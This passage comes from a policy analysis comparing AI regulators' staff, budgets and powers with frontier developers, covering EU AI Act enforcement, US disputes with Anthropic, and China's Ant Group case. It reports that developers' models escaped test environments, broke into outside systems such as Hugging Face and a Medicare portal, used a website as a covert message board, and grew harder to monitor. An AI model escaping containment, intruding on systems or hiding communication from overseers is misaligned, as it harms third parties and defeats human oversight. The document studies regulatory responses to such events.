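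Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them in technical roles. It began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. The AP's comparison with the American centre implies a current budget of about $80 million a year. The institute has priority access to public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI. It can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its recruits include senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at least two people from the EU AI Office.

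Frontier developers competed for the same specialists in London and Brussels, so their wealth can't explain why Britain hired faster than the EU. But no British law requires a developer to show the institute anything, so its access depends on companies continuing to find its tests useful, or at least believing that a refusal would embarrass them.

### Why 72,000 to 1 is a bad measure

The four largest builders of data centres plan at least $720 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, 72,000 times the American centre's $10 million.

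The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is nearly useless. Most of the $720 billion buys chips and buildings, which don't help a company in a dispute with a regulator. The four companies also don't include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models most need testing. If Congress gave the centre $84 million, the ratio would fall to about 8,600 to 1, but that wouldn't show whether $84 million is enough.

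Comparing a firm's revenue with its overseer's budget is slightly more useful, because AT&T provides a precedent. In 1970 AT&T's revenue was about 6,500 times the budget of the FCC bureau that regulated it. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $68 billion is about 6,800 times the American centre's budget and 850 times the British institute's. The FCC could not do its job properly at 6,500 to 1, so the American figure is a bad sign. But the FCC had to judge the costs of a national telephone network, while the centre only tests models, usually with the developer's help.

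Staff per supervised firm is a more relevant measure. The table compares AI overseers with supervisors of reactors, aircraft and banks. "Five developers" means OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI.

| Overseer | Staff | What they oversee | Staff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2024 | About 2,800 | 94 power reactors, plus other users of nuclear material | About 30 |
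| US aviation inspectors at Boeing and its main fuselage supplier, mid-2024 | About 30 | One aircraft maker's production | 30 |
| Federal examiners based at JPMorgan, 2012 | About 110 | One bank | 110 |
| EU AI safety unit, 2026 | About 40 | Five developers | 8 |
| British institute, 2025 | About 250 | Five developers | 50, without legal powers |
| American centre, 2026 | At most 28 on IFP's costs | Five developers | Fewer than 6, without legal powers |

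These figures make the AI overseers look better staffed than they are, because the EU unit must also deal with smaller developers. Spread over 30 firms, it has little more than one person for each. That may be enough for most of them, since the average American banking group in the study by Eisenbach and colleagues got less than one full-time supervisor from the Federal Reserve. But the leading developers are more like JPMorgan, which had a team of supervisors.

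The result changes if supervisors are counted relative to the firm's employees, though. JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, or one examiner for every 2,400. Eight officials supervising a developer with 5,000 employees would amount to one for every 625, so by that measure the EU's supervision looks better staffed. But an AI regulator has to keep up with the number of models, internal uses and incidents, and nobody publishes a full count of those.

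Regulators with plenty of staff can still look in the wrong place. In 2012 a group of JPMorgan traders in London lost about $6.2 billion. The New York Times reported at the time that none of the roughly 110 regulatory examiners based at the bank worked in the unit responsible. They had legal powers, but had judged that unit to be low-risk.

### What the EU has done with its powers

The AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives 24 August. That fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) says Virkkunen confirmed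 the requests on 29 August. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) says the Commission sent them on 1 September, but that was probably the day the news spread.

The Office asked the most advanced developers about safety and security. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. The 40-person unit making these requests will soon have many documents to review.

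In the summer, models at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October the Office asked both companies for more information after judging their voluntary disclosures inadequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

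The European Commission says it has so far only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and is assessing their replies. Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would then have taken four or five months from gaining its powers to open a case, which is quick for a large regulator but slow compared with the release of new models.

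The Commission may also lose, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and these incidents happened during testing. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, because lawmakers pictured a finished product rather than a model that could do damage during development. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around this if the incidents show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the exemption applies, the EU will have the right to recall a model from the market but no clear right to intervene before its release.

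#### The maximum fine

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in annual revenue. The maximum fine of 3% is $3 billion, or about 11 days of sales. If skipping a required safety step lets the developer release a model early and earn an extra $2 billion, and the Commission would catch and prove the violation half the time, the expected fine is $1.5 billion. The developer would then expect to gain $500 million by breaking the rule. The Commission would have to catch and prove the violation two times out of three for the developer to break even.

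The cap can also lag behind a firm's growth. Christoph notes that the Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, which works well for a firm that grows by 10% a year but badly for one that quadruples its revenue. If the same developer had $25 billion in revenue the year before, the cap would be $750 million, less than three days of current sales.

The same maximum fine applies to a developer that refuses to hand over information or give access to a model. A developer with $100 billion in revenue that expected a $3 billion fine if it handed over its documents could therefore be fined just as much for withholding them. A refusal might also push the Commission towards restricting the model. Losing the EU market would cost this developer $20 billion a year if a fifth of its customers were there.

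So the fine matters less than the threat of exclusion, and that threat depends on politicians. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, based on more than 20 interviews, which found that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. Voss, a member of von der Leyen's own party, said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

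#### The delays

In July 2026 the EU postponed another large part of the AI Act through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, had been due on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The delay is weaker evidence of frontier developers' power than it first appears, because it mostly helps the many ordinary companies that make or use high-risk systems and left the duties and fines for general-purpose models unchanged. National governments were also unprepared. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, though the deadline had been the previous August. But fear of falling behind economically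 did slow the law, and a government with that fear is easier to persuade to delay the next rule too.

### How long other cases have taken

In the United States, the main federal action against AI developers has come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has no special AI law to enforce. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation into possible consumer protection violations, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The companies can't decline a subpoena as they could a request from the American evaluator.

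The FTC can't fine a company for most first offences under its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. It has to obtain an order against the company first, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook came under such an order over privacy in 2012 and agreed to a $5 billion penalty for breaking it in 2019. The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the maximum share under the AI Act for providers of general-purpose models. Facebook's share price rose on news of the settlement, apparently because investors had feared something worse.

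Antitrust cases against the largest technology companies are a better guide to how long it takes to get from accusation to remedy. The American dates below start with the lawsuit, so they leave out earlier investigations.

| Case | Started | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission against Google, shopping search | November 2010 | €2.42 billion fine in June 2017; the EU's top court upheld it in September 2024 | Over 6 years to the fine, nearly 14 to the end of appeals |
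| US Justice Department against Google, search | October 2020 | Judge found an illegal monopoly in August 2024 and ordered remedies in September 2025 | Nearly 5 years, before appeals |
| FTC against Meta, purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp | December 2020 | Judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 | Nearly 5 years, no remedy |
| European Commission against Google, advertising technology | June 2021 | €2.95 billion fine in September 2025 | Over 4 years |
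| European Commission against Meta, use of personal data for advertising | March 2024 | €200 million fine in April 2025 | 13 months |

In two of these cases, the market changed during the litigation. The judge in the Google search case ordered the company to share some data with competitors and give up exclusive contracts, but did not make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines. In the Meta case, the judge held that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given the rise of TikTok. Both judges may well have been right. Still, a case that takes five years will often end with a judgment about a market that no longer exists, and AI changes faster than social media did.

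The last case in the table was much quicker because it was brought under a newer law, the Digital Markets Act, which lists what the largest platforms must and must not do, so the Commission didn't have to define a market or prove harm to competition. The AI Act also sets out duties in advance, so its first cases may take closer to 13 months than five years. But the €200 million fine was little more than 0.1% of Meta's annual revenue, and a company can pay a fine that small without changing much.

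Larger fines have had some effect on budgets, as Google's cash shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 showed. None of these results shows a company ignoring a final order. The companies seem to have spent their money in the years before an order, as the subversion model predicts.

### How officials learned of the 2026 incidents

The summer's break-ins are the best recent evidence on the knowledge gap. OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office. OpenAI wrote both the post and the report, so officials learned of the incident from the company whichever they read first. Anthropic likewise disclosed its own model's attacks on three organisations.

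Officials had less help with an earlier episode. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

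OpenAI may not have broken the law. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but is vague about how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future cases may not be. A developer that reads the rule narrowly can leave most incidents unreported and still claim to comply.

Public systems were affected too. Bot Mutiny, which tracks such incidents, lists access by OpenAI's agents to a portal of Medicare, the American government's health insurance programme for older people. A government is more likely to notice entry into its own systems than into a private company's, because it holds the access records. But those records don't help it find out what the developer knew beforehand.

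Huxiu cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. If so, OpenAI's records contained useful warning signs about two months before the public heard about the Hugging Face incident, and no regulator had a right to see those records at the time.

Regulators in other industries also learn of most accidents from the companies involved. Aviation authorities rely on airlines to report near-misses, but airlines have not outgrown them, because the authorities have detailed rules on what to report and inspectors who can check the maintenance logs. The EU now has the right to request similar information from AI companies, but it is still deciding what to request.

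Larger providers also seem to cooperate less. In March 2026, before the Commission could compel anyone, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including a training data summary that the Act already required (Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). One official's impression is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a firm with more to protect, and more lawyers, shares less until it has to.

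The cheapest way for regulators to narrow the gap may be to gather information from people outside the firm's official channels. In August the Commission opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on a developer's model. A regulator with 40 people can't watch every training run, but thousands of employees and customers see some of what happens. If a few of them report problems, the regulator is more likely to detect violations, without having to hire many more staff.

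### Proposals to strengthen regulators

#### Three plans in Congress

In early December 2026 Transformer counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator and evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator may find it hard to prove that a firm did anything wrong |
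| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Needs many expert staff at once, and misses what happens before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Approval before release, seemingly the strictest of these ideas, would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. Resident evaluators might have noticed the warning signs. But they could come to share the company's views, as critics have long said of bank examiners. Rotating them between companies would help with this but would sacrifice some expertise. Evaluators can also be stationed in the wrong part of a company, as examiners were at JPMorgan.

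An 18-month delay is short by the standards of railway law, but a developer that doubles in size every year would be almost three times as large by the time the rules took effect. Legislators could shorten the wait by letting the regulator demand records immediately and leaving the harder rules until later.

In an earlier Senate bill, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed an AI Safety Board in September, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A developer with $100 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 80 seconds. As drafted, the penalty would be serious only if a court counted each affected user or model copy as a separate violation, and the company would fight that interpretation for years.

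#### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to go further. They argue that the United States has spent decades stretching old laws over new technologies, as programmers patch bad code instead of rewriting it. In a recent example, the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart propose an agency that would enforce safety testing and deal with competition, data and surveillance, because AI developers depend on cloud computing, app stores and search engines that Congress never properly regulated either.

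The argument for a broad agency is that a firm can't escape it by moving questionable conduct into a neighbouring market. But the FCC also had a broad remit, and it neglected telephones in favour of broadcasting. An agency responsible for everything from app stores to bioweapons tests might similarly neglect whichever subject was hardest. It would also take years to build, and large companies might adapt to it faster than small ones. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that even a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

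#### Letting the industry pay

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested in the summer of 2026 that AI should have something like FINRA, the private body through which American brokers supervise one another. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Such a body could pay market salaries and would not need Congress to approve its budget.

Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and enforces nearly a century of securities law. Even with that oversight, the campaign group Better Markets doubts that FINRA does an adequate job. An AI version without a public regulator would have no authority to appeal to if its largest member refused to cooperate.

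An industry can fund its regulator without regulating itself. American nuclear operators pay fees that cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, and the agency remains a public body with the power to shut down reactors. A 0.1% charge on the capital expenditure of the four largest builders would raise about $720 million a year, more than eight times what IFP thinks the American centre needs.

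Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the firms it supervises. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks. Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15% of its income in the years before the bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency after concluding that it had been far too lenient. With only five leading developers, each might provide a fifth of an AI regulator's income. A legislature can reduce this danger by collecting the fees itself and fixing the regulator's budget for several years, so that the regulator can spend the same amount even if a firm leaves or quarrels with it.

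#### Paying specialists more

Forty specialists at $1 million each would cost $40 million a year. That is four times the American centre's budget, but a tiny sum for a government and far less than one maximum fine on a large developer. Higher salaries would help the EU most, since its pay scales leave little room to compete for people with rare skills.

The objections are mostly about fairness and motives. An inspector of nuclear plants might reasonably ask why an inspector of chatbots earns five times as much. Developers could raise their offers again, since a few million dollars is little to pay for a researcher who improves a model. Some staff would take the public job mainly to become more valuable to a developer later. A waiting period before officials can join a firm they supervised limits this, but it may also deter good candidates.

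Britain's experience suggests that governments don't have to match the top salaries. Many people will accept less money for work they consider important if governments hire them quickly and give them enough compute to do it well. Dropping a nationality rule or cutting a hiring process from six months to one costs almost nothing.

#### Using AI to supervise AI

Regulators could also use AI themselves. IFP notes that evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly or found a trick. A capable model could read these pages first and pass the doubtful parts to the evaluators. The ICC's clerks could only file their 110,000 railway papers, but even a small AI Office could use a model to search the documents that 30 companies send to Brussels, compare them for contradictions and check whether an incident in one filing is missing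 from another.

This would weaken the link between a regulator's headcount and what it can check, which matters if firms keep growing faster than public payrolls. The EU would still need people to decide what to investigate and to defend the decision in court. It would also need its own tests of the tool's accuracy, because without them it would struggle to tell a model that overlooks one incident in ten from one that overlooks none.

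The best AI models belong to the companies that regulators supervise. A regulator that used OpenAI's model to inspect OpenAI would become more dependent on the company and might miss problems that the model shares with its successors. It could instead use a competitor's model, or an open model running on public machines. Open models are only a few months behind the best ones, which is probably good enough for reading documents. But developers can also use AI to write longer filings and better legal arguments, and they have far more compute to run it on.

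Tools of this kind would be most useful to a regulator with independent records to check. Software can compare a developer's filing with a cloud company's bill in seconds, but only once someone has obtained the bill. In the open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups and researchers point out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

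## What happened when governments confronted AI developers

The heaviest government pressure on an AI developer in 2026 came from the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), a customer of Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the department agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department asked for terms that Anthropic would not accept.

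### Anthropic and the Department of War

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. Both limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts or alter a model once the department had installed it.

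On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, its contractors and other agencies. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make firms accept government orders and fill them first. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

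Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. In early March Hegseth made the label formal under two procurement laws.

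The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic more than the loss of the agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.15% of the annual revenue Anthropic was earning by the autumn. Anthropic rents most of its compute from large cloud companies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military. If its suppliers had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company might not have survived.

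The government soon retreated from that ban. Its lawyers told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received Hegseth's formal notice, the under secretary who had written the case against the company emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Claude only weeks earlier. The government evidently still wanted Anthropic's products, which weakened its threat to stop using them.

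#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the government had acted under two laws, and different courts review decisions under each. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Congress had written the law at issue to deal with adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model that nobody fully understands.

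The government won the other case. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the label during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference with military purchasing in wartime. On 25 September they upheld the label two to one.

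Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The second law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails. The majority held that good motives were no defence. It accepted that Anthropic had no hidden switch in Claude, but noted that the company shapes how each new version behaves and that the department would need new versions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" meant deception or sabotage, and warned that the next supplier would also have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

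On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

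The government's supporters have a reasonable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But an army has to know that a supplier's product will work in every lawful operation, and it cannot be sure of that if the supplier reserves control over some of them. This is a good reason to buy from somebody else, which even Lin agreed the department could do, but a much weaker reason to forbid other firms to deal with the supplier.

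So far neither side has forced the other to give in. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the department stopped buying. The company could also fight back by paying for years of litigation in two courts, which Russian bakeries facing an anti-monopoly commission could not do.

The knowledge gap helped the state in this case. At the appeal hearing in May, one judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Not understanding a product harms a regulator far more than a buyer, because a buyer can refuse the product for that reason, while a regulator usually has to prove that something is wrong with it.

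### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic suspended access to them. Export controls can also apply to customers inside the United States, because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. A developer that can't check its users' nationality may therefore have to block nearly all of them. The department can impose such a control by sending one company a letter, and Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual court review.

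The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer reports that it resulted from a contest to influence the president. Those involved included Trump's former chief AI adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick appears to have had less influence than they did. Wiles and Bessent later pressed his department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

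The Commerce Department's AI evaluator, now called CAISI, had little influence. Its staff seem to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Politico named seven officials who were contributing to the White House's first response to Mythos, and none worked at CAISI.

The government also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, but the government can make a developer wait because it can take a model off the market by letter. CAISI again played little part. In their published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the British institute with finding several weaknesses and the American centre with none. The American testers may still have found some, since the administration had stopped them from publishing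 their assessments in June.

These episodes are strong evidence that developers have not outgrown the American state. Anthropic, one of the world's richest AI companies, withdrew its best products because the government told it to, and lost sales as a result. But the restrictions did not last. By November Anthropic was selling a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked first among all models.

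It is much harder to tell whether blocking Mythos and Fable made anyone safer. Under the Hepburn Act, the Interstate Commerce Commission had to hold a hearing and rule against a railway's existing rate before setting a new one, so outsiders could see why it had acted. No comparable public process decided what Anthropic had to fix. Companies can learn which advisers to contact from such a decision, but they still won't know which tests a model must pass.

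### The White House agreement

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page agreement on AI safety, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to adopt robust internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, point out that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

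The government used no legal power to get these promises, and it gained none. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". He promised that, after consulting the industry, he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Earlier that day he had said he would never stifle the technology's growth.

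Researchers disagreed about whether the agreement was worth having. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. Robin Jia, who also teaches there, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the summer's hacking incidents.

Outside auditors could be useful, but it matters who chooses them and who checks their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts, and Congress then created a public board to inspect auditors. A draft House bill would similarly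 let CAISSI license auditors of AI models, but it would not require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations.

The agreement is enforceable to a limited extent. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and shareholders can sue if a listed company misleads them. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise as vague as "robust internal controls". The text suggests that it may make sense to write these steps into law "over time".

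A developer may also hold back a product without being ordered to. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. That is a good sign about OpenAI's internal checks, but the company set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so the halt is little evidence about public oversight.

### Ant Group and Alibaba

China's treatment of Ant Group is the clearest recent example of a state subduing a very large technology firm. Ant, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay, which had about a billion users. In November 2020, Ant was about to raise some $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale ever, at a valuation of more than $300 billion.

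On 24 October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech that accused Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and criticised regulators for stifling innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale. The Wall Street Journal later reported that President Xi Jinping had personally made the decision.

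The regulators had a serious concern. Ant had arranged about 2.15 trillion yuan of loans, but banks and other investors had supplied roughly 98% of the money and would bear most of the losses. Draft rules published on 2 November would have required online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan made jointly with a bank. If this had applied to all of Ant's loans, its share would have risen from about 43 billion yuan to 645 billion. But officials had known about Ant's business for years, so the speech probably explains the timing better than the loans do.

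In December 2020, China's market regulator began investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. Less than four months later, it fined the company 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), 4% of its domestic revenue in 2019. Alibaba accepted the penalty and publicly thanked the regulator. Reuters reported that the regulator's antitrust bureau then had about 40 staff, as many as the EU's AI safety unit in 2026. The regulator won quickly because the country's leadership wanted it to, and because no Chinese court was likely to overrule a decision the leadership supported.

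Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July, Ant paid a further fine of about 7.1 billion yuan and offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly three-quarters less than in 2020. Alibaba's market value fell by a similar proportion in the two years after the halted sale. The campaign against technology firms, which spread to ride-hailing and private tutoring, caused some of that fall, as did competition and Covid lockdowns.

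Investors could not tell which business the government would target next, and by 2023 it was trying to win back private companies. In February 2025, Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders. Alibaba is now one of China's main AI developers, so the state again needs a firm it had punished. These consequences did not spare Alibaba or Ant, but they probably made the government more cautious about punishing companies this way again.

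### Decisive force, but little expertise

Some people conclude from clashes like these that the state still holds decisive power over firms within its territory. Another conclusion is that it exercises this power through political discretion rather than through a capable regulator.

| Case | Did the government get what it wanted? | Who decided | Influence of specialist officials |
|---|---|---|---|
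| Limits on military use of Claude | Not from Anthropic, so it turned to other suppliers | The president and the Secretary of War | Security officials had cleared Anthropic after 18 months of vetting, and Hegseth labelled it a risk anyway |
| Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | Yes, for a time | Presidential advisers and cabinet members | They ran tests, to little effect |
| White House agreement | Yes, but it asked for little | The president and company leaders | No sign of any |
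| Ant Group and Alibaba | Yes, at a high cost | Probably Xi, acting through regulators | They wrote the lending rules and ran the antitrust case |

The cases support the first conclusion well if "force" means the power to stop, exclude or fine a firm, but less well if it means the power to make a firm do something new, because Anthropic never agreed to the department's clause.

The second conclusion holds for the American cases. The evidence from China is more mixed, since Xi's backing and the regulators' own work both mattered. Discretion has the advantage of speed. The White House could block a model within days, while antitrust cases against Google and Meta took almost five years. But discretion also gives companies a reason to please the president instead of making their products safer. In its harshest action against a developer in 2026, the US government punished the company for insisting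 on limits, two of which the company considered essential to safety.

Executive discretion can also make the state cheaper to influence. A firm that wants to defeat an agency, a court and a legislature has to spend money on all three, but a firm that needs a favour from the White House may have to persuade only two or three advisers. This fits Ian Bremmer's revised thesis, that state and corporate power are fusing, better than the idea that firms have escaped the state.

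These cases do not show how often states prevail in general. Like those of the railways and AT&T, they became famous largely because a government acted. If governments prevailed in all four famous clashes but quietly backed down in 36 others, they would have prevailed only 10% of the time. The three American cases also involve the same president and many of the same companies within a single year, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

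### Could a state take over a frontier developer?

The United States government has several legal ways to go further than Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act.

| Route | What the government could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make a developer accept government orders and fill them first | It may not cover a product that doesn't exist yet, such as a model retrained to drop its refusals |
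| Seizure by presidential order | Take control at once in an emergency | In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorised it |
| Compulsory purchase | Take the company's property for public use | The Constitution requires fair compensation |
| New law | Create a state monopoly, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did for nuclear materials | Congress has to pass it, and owners can still claim compensation |
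| Rescue | Lend to a failing developer in return for shares, as with General Motors in 2009 | The developer must first need the money |

The Defense Production Act also has an old fine of at most $10,000 for a company that wilfully disobeys an order. Anthropic was earning that much about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026. But the act allows a year in prison as well, which executives would take more seriously.

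A developer's market value is the right figure to compare with a state's resources only in a compulsory purchase, because it is roughly what the owners could demand. Anthropic was worth between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion when it went public, or 30 to 40% of what the American government collects in a year. The United States could borrow that much, but few other countries could, and most have no leading developer within their borders to seize.

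A state that overcame the legal obstacles to seizing an AI developer might still gain very little. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier developer, argues that a forced takeover would destroy most of what made the company valuable. jhallard describes research there as closer to a professional sports team than a steel mill. There is no written recipe for a leading model, and much of the knowledge belongs to a few researchers who are often already rich, care about the company's mission and can move to a competitor whenever they like.

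jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refuses military tasks. The work takes twice as long as usual because people stop staying late. Three or four important researchers leave, and their teams need reorganising. Investors then worry that the government might take the company's technology, so Anthropic struggles to raise the money it has promised to spend on compute. The government guarantees its loans and asks for board seats and security clearances in return, which slows everything down further. In the end it controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

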